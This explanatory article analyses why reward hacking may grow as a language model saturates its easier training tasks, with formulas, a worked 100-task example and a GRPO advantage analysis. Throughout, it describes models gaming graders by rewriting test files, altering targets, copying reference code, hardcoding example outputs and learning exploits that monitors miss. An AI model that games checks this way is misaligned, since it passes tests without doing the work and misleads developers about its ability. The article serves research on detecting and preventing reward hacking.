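# Why gaming the grader can pay more once a model has solved its easier training tasks

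## What rewards a model in training, and what changes as it solves tasks?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns a high reward in training without doing what its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of language models use this method widely for mathematics and programming, where software can do the scoring. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

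The grader is the software that scores the model's responses. It may run unit tests on code, compare a final answer with an answer key, or be a second language model that judges the response. All of these make mistakes. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so when the grader wrongly accepts a response, the model can learn to produce more like it.

One argument about reward hacking is that once a model has learned to solve the easier tasks, most of the reward it has yet to earn is in tasks that are hard, faulty or impossible, and fooling the grader may be the easiest way to get it. This argument depends on how a training run assigns reward and how the set of tasks changes as the model improves.

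### One task, from prompt to update

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a coding task small enough to follow by hand. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For the numbers 2, 5 and 10 and a target of 20, one solution is 2 × 5 + 10. The prompt contains solution.py, which holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which holds a function that checks the arithmetic and the use of the numbers.

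The model first writes several responses to the same prompt, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader runs test.py for each response and gives a reward of 1 if the test returns True without an error, and 0 otherwise. Khalifa and colleagues also add a basic reward for correct formatting, which does not matter here. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses that scored above the other attempts at the task more probable and those that scored below them less probable. Training repeats this cycle on other tasks.

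The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model with eight billion parameters. Each training batch held 128 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 2,048 responses, and the reasoning stages took 1,480 updates.

The task pool, the set of tasks a run draws from, usually contains messier problems than number puzzles. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers turn public code repositories into training tasks. They take an old bug report and the fix that closed it, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and ask the model to resolve the report. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, determine the reward. Some runs also reward partial success. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes. A reward of 0 or 1 is enough to state the argument.

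### Three kinds of response

A response can also score 1 on the number puzzle without solving it. It can rewrite test.py to always return True, or it can leave the test alone and change the target in solution.py from 20 to 17, so that 2 + 5 + 10 passes. Khalifa and colleagues saw both, in different models. Each is an exploit, meaning a response that the grader accepts although it does not do the intended task.

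Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, accordingly divide all responses into three groups: correct ones, accepted ones that are wrong, and rejected ones. If *p*<sub>G</sub> is the probability that the model produces a correct response and *p*<sub>H</sub> the probability that it produces an exploit, the expected reward is

*p* = *p*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>.

The honest solve rate, *p*<sub>G</sub>, is the share of attempts that did what the task intended. The graded pass rate, *p*, is the share that the grader accepted. Only *p*, the sum of honest and gamed passes, enters the training objective.

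Suppose that 6 of 16 attempts at the puzzle contain a valid expression, 2 rewrite the test and 8 fail. The graded pass rate is 50% and the honest solve rate is 37.5%. Later in training, the same puzzle might yield 3 valid expressions, 11 rewritten tests and 2 failures. The reward curve would show only the rise in the graded pass rate to 87.5%, even though the honest solve rate had halved to 18.75%.

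Moya and colleagues produced an extreme version of this with a small language model. The task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, though only 2.2% of all responses were correct. The researchers had made the exploit easy to find by including a hint in every prompt that began incorrectly but ended with the right two digits, and by using exploits as 30% of the examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The result shows how far the acceptance rate can exceed the rate of correct answers, but not how often this happens.

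Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone are not enough, in general, to tell whether accepted responses are correct. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong, and keep the grader, the tasks and the starting model the same. Prompts, responses, rewards and parameter updates then follow exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so no monitor that relies only on this record can tell them apart. A developer needs another source of information about correctness, such as a person who checks a sample of responses. In the number puzzle, the researchers can get this information easily by testing each expression against the original numbers and target. They do not use the results of this test in training.

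A program with an ordinary bug also counts as an exploit in this sense if the tests omit the inputs on which it fails, and the update reinforces it just as it would a rigged test. Published hacking rates do not all use the same definition of hacking. In one of their two coding environments, Deng and colleagues let the model write the function that evaluates its code. They label a response as hacking if this function is rigged, even if the program is correct or fails anyway. Their hacking rate can therefore exceed the share of responses that are accepted but wrong.

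### How a task pool changes over a run

At the start of a run, a model passes some tasks in the pool far more often than others. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tracked how pass rates changed as Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of about four billion parameters, trained on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share of problems that the model answered correctly on every attempt in a group rose from near zero to more than half within 50 training steps, then settled at around 75%. At step 250, the model still failed every attempt on about 5% of the problems, which left only about a fifth with a mix of passes and failures.

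A task is saturated when the model solves it on nearly every attempt. The model can then gain almost no further reward from it, and learns almost nothing more, because the update compares attempts at the same task and their rewards barely differ. Xu and colleagues estimate that roughly 3,000 of their 12,000 problems were still useful late in the run.

These counts come from a grader, so some tasks could look solved because the model exploits it, though that seems unlikely to matter much for this pool. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer matchers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. But in coding tasks where the model can edit the test file, a pass rate of 100% can mean either that the model has learned to solve the task or that it has learned to cheat.

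Developers speed up the shift towards harder tasks when they remove those the model has already mastered. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes refiltering the data between major training stages, using the current model, and removing the tasks with the highest pass rates, which raised the minimum difficulty each time.

A model's success rate does not rise on every task during training. *ROSS* (2026) follows one problem about functional equations through a training run, with eight attempts at each of five points. The model solved it 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 times, an overall rate of 15%, while the average over the whole training set was 74.3%. Counts from so few attempts are noisy, so a zero does not prove that the true success rate is zero. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will still fail all of 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

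### Three reasons for a zero

Some tasks still earn the model zero reward for long stretches. The reward log looks the same whether such a task is too hard for now, impossible, or wrongly graded, but the model's prospects for honest improvement depend heavily on which it is.

**The task is too hard for now.** *T1* (2026) describes the training of an agent that works in a computer terminal. When reinforcement learning began, the agent could not fully solve many of the tasks, and under a reward of 0 or 1 every failed attempt scored zero, even if it had met some of the requirements. A model can learn to solve such tasks during training. *PRISM* (2026) tracked coding tasks on which Granite-3.3, a model with eight billion parameters, had failed all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. Its pass rate on them rose steadily during the run. How long a task stays too hard depends partly on the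 run's resources, because the model might solve it if given more attempts or longer ones.

**The task is impossible.** The instructions may contradict the tests, a necessary file may be missing, or the prompt may ask the model to prove a false statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found unprovable statements in benchmarks for machine-checked proofs. Honest practice can't raise the pass rate on such a task.

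**The tests reject correct answers.** Moya and colleagues leave this case out of their main analysis by assuming that the grader accepts every correct answer, but real graders don't always do so. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *TinyV* (2025) examined a rule-based grader on 95,000 mathematics prompts and found that it had rejected correct responses on 40,000 of them, mostly because of differences in language. Some of those prompts may still have scored above zero, since the grader may have accepted other correct responses to them. Coding tasks have the same problem when a test requires a detail that isn't in the task description.

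Graders may also wrongly reject correct answers more often on hard problems, where these errors are hardest to notice. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a grader without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If other graders behave similarly, the tasks that still score zero late in a run will include a disproportionate number that the model can solve.

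A model can still earn reward on a task even if the grader wrongly rejects some correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) programmed a grader to reject correct answers written in a particular mathematical notation. Their models stopped using the notation, began to receive reward for correct work, and finished training with performance close to what they would have reached with a perfect grader. A task is unsolvable only if no honest response in any form can pass, either because the task is impossible or because its grader is broken.

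The reason honest attempts score 0 matters less for the incentive to cheat than for honest work. A response that rewrites the test file scores 1 whether the task is hard, impossible or misgraded. Cheating only works if the grader can be exploited, though, and a strict answer matcher may reject correct answers and still be difficult to fool.

### What the claim asserts

A model's remaining honest gain is the reward it could still add by solving tasks properly, up to the best rate it can reach in the run. Its remaining exploit gain is the reward it could add by switching from honest attempts to exploits. The claim is that the honest gain shrinks faster than the exploit gain over a run, so exploits become more rewarding relative to honest work.

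The ZAYA1-8B team reports something similar from its own training runs. Near saturation, small grader errors, incomplete code tests and similar faults "can dominate the remaining gradient signal", meaning whatever still changes the model's parameters. The team could usually trace a stalled run to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or faults that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. This is one team's account, without a controlled comparison, and it concerns stalled runs more than exploits.

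Even if the relative payoff of exploits rises during training, a model can learn an exploit before honest gains run out if the exploit is easier than the task from the start. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) placed hints to the answer in mathematics prompts and varied how hard the hints were to use. With a direct hint, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Hints that took one, two or three steps of reasoning to decode only delayed this.

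An incentive to exploit the grader has no effect on a model that never produces the exploit among its attempts, because the update then has nothing to reinforce. The claim therefore doesn't predict that every run ends in exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the number puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to exploit it and the other six got better at the arithmetic. After fine-tuning on examples of which about 1.2% contained exploits, some of the other six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning, but its rate of cheating stayed near zero.

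The initial share of exploits among accepted responses also matters in simpler systems. Moya and colleagues simulated a basic learner with that share set to 10%, 30% or 50%. At 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded run while reward rose. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined. At 10%, both correctness and reward rose.

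## Why would gaming the grader become the cheapest reward left?

The argument has three premises: honest gains shrink as a model solves more of its tasks, a good exploit works about as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, and the training algorithm reinforces any response that scores above the model's other attempts at the same task, regardless of how it got that score. If all three are true, exploits account for a growing share of the reward still available to the model, even if they never become more effective. They can also be easy to learn, because the same exploit may work on many tasks, while further honest progress may require a different skill for each.

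### What the premises assume

Once a model solves a task almost every time, it can gain almost no more reward by solving it honestly. On harder tasks, the highest pass rate it can reach in practice may be well below 100%, because its size, the length of its responses or the number of updates limits what it can learn in the training run. As the model improves on a fixed set of tasks, it has less honest reward left to gain, as long as that highest reachable pass rate doesn't change.

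The premise about exploits is most plausible when the model can tamper with the grader or reuse a finished answer. In the number puzzle, making test.py return True takes the same line of code whatever the numbers are. In a more realistic case, described in *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task supplied a working reference program and asked for a kernel that produced the same output, preferably faster. In early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference program or called it from their own code. A copy gives the right output however hard the kernel is to write.

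Under the scoring rule, copying the reference could earn more than writing an original kernel that worked. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference. A copy that ran at the reference's speed would score 1.3, while an original kernel that was correct but half as fast would score 0.8. Baronio and colleagues responded with stricter checks that gave a score of 0 to any response that used the reference library's ready-made functions.

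Each training update uses only responses the model has already produced, and moves the model a small step from its current behaviour. The update has no information about how much reward the model could earn in total.

### Measuring what is left to gain

For each task *i*, let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the model's current honest solve rate and *r*<sub>i</sub> the best honest rate it can reach in the run. Let *e* be the exploit's success rate, meaning the share of attempted exploits that the grader accepts. Then

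remaining honest gain = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

remaining exploit gain = Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, *e* − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

Both sums give the number of extra passes the model could gain on average if it attempted every task once. The "max" sets the exploit gain to zero on tasks where honest attempts already pass more often than exploits would, since switching there would lose reward. The formulas assume the model is not cheating yet, so its honest solve rate equals its graded pass rate. The sums compare two ways of earning reward, and adding them would double-count passes that either a solution or an exploit could supply.

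To see how they change, suppose a pool has 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy, 30 are of medium difficulty and 10 are impossible. The model knows an exploit that works 90% of the time on any of them, so *e* = 0.9.

| Tasks | Best honest rate | Honest solve rate, start → late | Honest gain, start → late | Exploit gain, start → late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 1.0 | 0.5 → 0.98 | 30 → 1.2 | 24 → 0 |
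| 30 medium | 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.55 | 15 → 1.5 | 24 → 10.5 |
| 10 impossible | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| All 100 | | | 45 → 2.7 | 57 → 19.5 |

The exploit gain is about 1.3 times the honest gain at the start (57 ÷ 45) and about 7.2 times the honest gain late in the run (19.5 ÷ 2.7). The easy tasks, which initially supplied 24 of the 57 points of exploit gain, now supply none. The impossible tasks make up only a tenth of the pool but supply almost half of the remaining exploit gain.

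### Relative and absolute payoff

In the example, the exploit gain fell by about two thirds. The ratio of exploit gain to honest gain rose only because the honest gain fell by 94%. A model that switches to exploits late in this run adds less reward than it would have by switching at the start.

The average advantage of an exploit over an honest attempt doesn't grow on individual tasks either. On an impossible task, it is 0.9 points both at the start and late in the run. It shrinks from 0.8 to 0.35 on a medium task and from 0.4 to -0.08 on an easy one, where honest attempts end up scoring higher. If a model learned each behaviour separately, at a speed that depended only on these differences, exploits would spread no faster late in the run than early. So the rising ratio matters only if honest learning and cheating affect each other.

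Training on easy tasks probably affects how a model approaches hard ones, because the same parameters produce its responses to every task. An update that strengthens honest problem-solving on an easy task may also make honest attempts more likely on a hard one. Once the model has solved the easy tasks, those updates stop, and nothing offsets the reinforcement of exploits elsewhere. Some training algorithms also rescale small differences in reward, and developers often remove solved tasks from the pool. Both practices can turn a larger relative reward for exploits into stronger reinforcement of them.

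In the example, the exploit gain exceeds the honest gain from the first step, and on the average easy task the exploit passes 90% of the time, against 50% for honest attempts. A model that discovers the exploit that early could abandon solutions it was still improving. On the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues saw some models give up correct solutions in favour of cheating, while others turned to exploits only after their honest performance had levelled off. Saturation can explain the models that had levelled off, but those that gave up correct solutions fit a simpler explanation, that the exploit earned more reward than honest work all along.

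### The exploit must first be found

The example assumes that the model already knows the exploit. If only one response in 10,000 contains it, a round of 16 attempts at each of the 100 tasks (1,600 responses) has about a 15% chance of producing it at least once. After ten rounds the chance is about 80%. Until the exploit appears, training has no gain to act on, even though the formula gives a gain of 19.5 late in the run. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from Prime Intellect, which offers hosted model training, lists a nonzero starting frequency among the conditions for reward hacking. It describes rare exploits as slow to take hold, but not safe.

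A model's first attempts at an exploit may also fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt told them to. For roughly the first ten updates, many responses overwrote it with tests that their own programs could not pass. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 updates, they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

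In the example's terms, the exploit's success rate, *e*, started low and rose during training. If *e* is 0.3 at the start, the remaining exploit gain is 9, a fifth of the honest gain. If *e* reaches 0.9 by the late stage, the exploit gain more than doubles to 19.5, and its ratio to the honest gain rises from 0.2 to 7.2. Some of the growing incentive to cheat in a real run may therefore come from better exploits rather than from saturated tasks.

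A model can know how to exploit the grader well before it starts doing so regularly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports tests of a model at successive points in training. The model's ability to judge the correctness of its own work passed a set threshold at about step 27, its recognition of what the grader rewarded at about step 47, and its reasoning about how to exploit the grader at about step 103. Sustained reward hacking began only at about step 164. The ratio of exploit gain to honest gain could therefore be high for some time before a model's behaviour changes, so it is a poor predictor of exactly when the change will happen.

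Once a model has found an exploit, it may not need to search again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied already trained models playing text games with a file system in which the researchers had planted exploits. In one test, three models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the solution in a hidden file, and could remember the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find and use the solution, but after doing so once they almost always did it again. No training took place, so this repetition came from their memory of earlier games. Reinforcement in training would have a similar effect.

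### Exploits can be difficult or risky

A grader that rewards only passing does not penalize the model for effort. A difficult exploit is less attractive because it fails more often or because the model runs out of room before completing it, and both reduce *e*. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of their planted exploits. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted, the key was in another directory, and both were hidden among decoys. They report that the models cheated less when the exploit was harder.

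A penalty can similarly make honest work the better choice on average. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment where a response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 points if it passed the tests, which the model could overwrite. They calculated that if a monitor identified cheating with 90% accuracy and triggered a penalty, an exploit would have an expected reward of 0.8. An honest attempt would have an expected reward of about 1.25, given a solve rate of about 35% and allowing for false alarms.

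Honest code had not become the better choice on every task. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, honest code that compiles earns at most 0.5 points, which is less than 0.8. The 90% figure came from a simulated monitor with random errors, so the model had no pattern to learn. When Wong and colleagues trained against real monitors, the model learned to write exploits the monitors missed. A penalty that lowers *e* early in a run may therefore become less effective later.

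The 100-task example behaves similarly. Suppose a monitor catches half of the successful exploits and cancels their reward, so that *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The exploit gain is then 15 at the start of the run, a third of the honest gain. Late in the run, the exploit gain is only 4.5, all of it from impossible tasks, but this is still 1.7 times the honest gain because the honest gain has almost disappeared.

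### Some exploits fit only one task

Rewriting a test file works wherever the model can edit the file, but a program that passes because its tests omit one particular case may be useless on every other task. If the exploit in the example worked on only a tenth of the tasks in each group, the exploit gain would drop to 5.7 at the start and 1.95 late in the run, and the ratio of exploit gain to honest gain would be 0.13 and 0.72. The ratio would still grow by the same factor, but honest work would offer more reward throughout.

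A model might instead find a different exploit for each task, which would in theory restore the full gain, but it would have to discover each one separately. If one attempt in 10,000 at a given task contains that task's exploit, the chance of finding it in 16 attempts is only about 0.16%.

The distinction between general and specific exploits isn't sharp, because a general habit can produce an answer that works on only one problem. In one environment that Deng and colleagues built, the prompt showed example tests, and code that passed only those examples still earned full reward. One response to a colouring problem returned the three expected numbers for the three example inputs and 0 for anything else. Copying the expected outputs works wherever the prompt shows them, even though those three numbers are useless on another problem.

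Early in these runs, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and obvious copying was much rarer. Copying still came to dominate, possibly because it transfers between problems, whereas a faulty program that passes by luck is of little use on the next one. Deng and colleagues also fitted a simulator to their training runs to estimate how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt encourages exploits on others. The three prompts with the strongest estimated influence all produced this kind of shortcut, with code that made no real attempt to solve the general problem.

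### Hard tasks may become solvable

The best reachable rate, *r*<sub>i</sub>, is the least certain quantity in the definitions because no one knows it during the run. A model may learn a technique that lets it solve a whole class of problems, or developers may change the training set-up. Baronio and colleagues found that reward levelled off after about 50 steps when their model had a single attempt at each kernel. Many of its kernels scored zero even though they needed only a small correction. When the model could see the results and revise its work over four turns, reward rose steadily through a 40-step run, so the single-attempt format was partly responsible for the apparent limit on honest progress.

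In the 100-task example, suppose a similar change late in the run raises the best reachable rate on medium tasks from 0.6 to 1.0. The honest gain rises from 2.7 to 14.7, while the exploit gain stays at 19.5. The ratio of exploit gain to honest gain falls from 7.2 to 1.3, close to where it began. If the model then learns to solve the medium tasks 95% of the time, exploits no longer increase reward on them, and the exploit gain falls to the 9 points from the impossible tasks. The honest gain returns to 2.7, so the ratio is 3.3. New skills can delay and reduce the shift towards exploits, but they can't remove the part that comes from impossible tasks.

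*SpecBench* (2026) compares how finished coding agents performed on tests they could see and on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though none closed it completely. This suggests that more capable models replace some gaming with real solutions. But if the training reward came only from visible tests that a model already passed, it would get no extra reward for doing better on the hidden ones.

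### How published versions of the argument differ

A post by Prime Intellect comes closest to making the full argument. It draws on experiments in which a small model could earn a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The post describes reward hacking as a competition between gradients, the directions in which different rewards push the model's parameters. Each response carries little information, so the visible task and the hidden bonus compete for influence over the update. The bonus wins when the visible task is "saturated or unreachable", meaning that the model has already solved it or cannot make progress on it.

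Unlike with most exploits, the model can collect the hidden bonus while solving the task, by using the word in the same response. It doesn't have to give up honest reward, so the comparison *e* − *p*<sub>i</sub> doesn't apply. The idea of a fixed budget of influence also needs another assumption. If the update simply added the two rewards' gradients together, the push from the bonus would be the same size whether or not the model could still improve on the visible task. A flat visible reward strengthens the bonus's effect only if the algorithm rescales differences in reward, or if learning one behaviour interferes with learning the other.

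Wu and Tang make the narrower claim that the model returns to cheating because honest reward is scarce, so its behavior depends on the "relative reward landscape". They tested this by limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner successful cheating took over in both models. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still went back to cheating. The results with the limit are good evidence that honest work and exploits compete, because the limit weakens the training signal for honest work without making the exploit any easier. They are weaker evidence about saturation, because these models turned to successful cheating after about 25 updates, when they had solved few of their problems.

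Baronio and colleagues had given a similar explanation in 2025, in a short discussion of their early failures. They wrote that reward hacking typically emerges when a model's abilities fall short of the task. If the model produces no correct kernel, exploits are likely to be the only responses with a positive score, and training reinforces them heavily. To reduce this shortfall, they started from a stronger model, but it still found a partial exploit. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, it combined the simple ones and left the computationally demanding one to the existing library.

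In both of these accounts, tasks that are too hard can encourage cheating from the first update. Deng and colleagues also found that a run that began with easy problems reached widespread cheating earlier than many alternatives. They suggest that correct responses may have become rarer as the hard problems arrived, and so competed less with cheating, but they did not test this separately. Their explanation also depends on the order of the tasks, whereas the saturation argument applies to tasks drawn at random from one pool throughout training.

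*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that features such as long answers and deferential formatting spread because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This resembles the premise that exploits stay easy while tasks get harder, but it applies from the start of training, even while the model can still earn more reward by solving tasks honestly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the cost argument a mathematical form. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort towards the tasks that an employer can measure. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the true value of aspect *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> its weight in the evaluation, the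 system behaves as though a measured aspect were worth

λ*v*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − λ)*w*<sub>i</sub>

and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*<sub>i</sub>. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designer's real goal. Suppose, as an invented case, that two aspects are equally valuable, the evaluation measures only one, both weights are 1 and λ is 0.5. The measured aspect then counts for 1 and the unmeasured one for 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system spends 80% of its effort on the measured aspect, although the designer would prefer an even split.

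Effort has diminishing returns in this model, which is similar to saturation. But the result describes a single equilibrium, with no training steps and no tasks that the system gradually solves. It predicts that a system at any stage of training will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out, but not that this neglect grows as gains from honest work disappear.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that research on reward hacking lacks a theory of when and why it happens, and looks to criminology for hypotheses without claiming that machines are offenders. Accounts based on competing rewards are at least partial theories of when cheating spreads in training. They are less useful for explaining why a finished model cheats in one attempt and not the next, because its parameters no longer change.

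*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on pressure. The researchers used everyday stories with no examples of cheating to extract a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, this activity rose over the steps before an exploit. Reducing it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, made the model cheat less often, but a larger reduction caused it to read failed tests as passed.

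This explanation fits the argument about remaining gains. Training could reward exploits mainly on tasks where honest attempts fail, and the model could learn to use them when it detects signs of failure. The experiments do not show that the signal developed this way, and its relation to cheating varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished attempts that ended in cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may indicate little more than that the task is going badly.

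## How does the training algorithm amplify a rare exploit?

Many of the runs described so far used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the differences in reward between responses to the same task. The rescaling gives a rare accepted response an unusually large influence on the update, whether it is correct or an exploit. It also keeps updates large when little reward is left to gain from solving tasks correctly, so the relative reward from exploits can matter even while their absolute reward falls.

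### One accepted response among sixteen

For each task, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards are spread out. This gives the response's advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that response more or less probable. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the grader accepts a share *p* of the group, the average is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows, the advantages are then

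accepted response: √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

rejected response: −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

If 8 of 16 responses pass, each passing response has an advantage of 1 and each failing one has −1. If only one passes, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures has about −0.26. An exploit that is the only response to pass is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly as a correct answer in a group where half the responses pass. If 15 of 16 pass, an exploit among those 15 has an advantage of only about 0.26.

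Mroueh also proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. Gupta and Joshi point out that this kind of result holds for any reward that is either 0 or 1, so it also applies to responses the grader wrongly accepts.

The advantage describes the push on one response. For the group as a whole, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if *k* of *n* responses pass, the size of the update is proportional to

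√(*k*(*n* − *k*))/*n*.

In a group of 16 responses, the total positive push is 0.24 if one response passes and 0.5 if eight pass, so a group whose only pass is an exploit moves the model about half as much as an evenly split group. But the lone exploit receives all of that 0.24, whereas an exploit that shared its group with seven correct responses would receive an eighth of 0.5, or about 0.06.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. For example, code might earn 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. If one program in a group of 16 compiles but fails the tests, and the other 15 score zero, its advantage is 3.9. It would have the same advantage if it also passed the tests. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a related problem with partial credit. On hard tasks, where most responses score badly, a failed response can have a positive advantage because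 the others score worse. An exploit that works on only part of the grader can therefore become more common on a task the model never passes.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. For a group of *n* responses to a task with pass rate *p*, this happens with probability *p*<sup>n</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate over 64 attempts at each. Groups of eight would give no signal on 44% of the problems, and groups of 16 on 32%. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) counted only the groups in which every response failed, in a training run with 16 responses per problem. These made up nearly 45% of groups early in the run and about 35% at the end.

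On an impossible task, every honest attempt fails, so a group with only honest attempts produces no update. If 1% of the model's attempts contain a working exploit, a group of 16 includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 15%. The other 85% of groups don't change the model, so every reward-driven update from the task favours the exploit. Once all 16 responses contain the exploit, the advantages return to zero, and the task produces no update that would discourage it.

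Some researchers have tried to train on groups in which every response fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares each reward with a fixed reference value, so the update moves the model away from failed responses even in these groups. With groups of four, this method reached 73.8% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8% compared with 81.7%.

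The same paper proves that an update from a group of failed attempts raises the chance that at least one of several attempts will pass. This can help the model find a solution when one exists, but only an exploit can pass an impossible task, so the proof implies that the update would make the model more likely to find one. The reported gains come from ordinary mathematics problems, where this risk is probably small.

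### Refilling the batch

As a model masters its training tasks, more groups of responses pass entirely, so fewer groups contribute to each update. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and academic partners, introduced dynamic sampling as a remedy. The training software keeps drawing tasks, discarding those on which all responses pass or all fail, until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this to the paper's other changes raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The benefit may not be general, since *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that dynamic sampling requires substantially more computation without guaranteeing better performance.

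Refilling also changes how much each type of task contributes to the update. In the earlier pool of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 impossible tasks, suppose the model uses a working exploit in 1% of attempts at the impossible tasks and nowhere else. One pass through the pool in groups of 16 then yields about 1.5 mixed groups from impossible tasks, both at the start and late in the run, while the number from solvable tasks falls from about 84 to 47. Groups containing exploits therefore rise from 1.7% to 3.1% of a refilled batch.

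That change is small, but it accelerates near full saturation. If the model solved all 90 solvable tasks 99.9% of the time, about half of the groups in a refilled batch would come from exploits on impossible tasks. Without refilling, those 1.5 groups would contribute the same amount to the gradient throughout, and only the contribution from honest solutions would shrink. Even then, the optimiser can make the steps shrink less than the gradients. Adam, a common choice for language models, does this by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

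A run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) may show how a few tasks can dominate training. The model learned nothing from GRPO on a set of 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but did learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suggest that most of the 30 prompts had stopped producing mixed groups and that the few others therefore dominated the updates. They did not report how many groups had zero advantage, so this explanation is untested.

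Dynamic sampling usually filters out an impossible task while its exploit is still rare. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the method tends to discard very hard tasks along with very easy ones, which concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. An impossible task with a 1% exploit rate fails the filter 85% of the time. If the rate reaches 10%, the task passes 81% of the time, and in the reward log it looks like a hard task that the model is starting to solve.

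Methods designed to learn more from hard tasks can strengthen this effect. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of responses sampled per task so that even tasks with low pass rates give a training signal. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, the chance of sampling it at least once rises from 15% with 16 responses to 47% with 64. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to rare correct responses on hard tasks. Both methods use the grader to identify correct responses, so on a faulty task they would reinforce the exploit instead.

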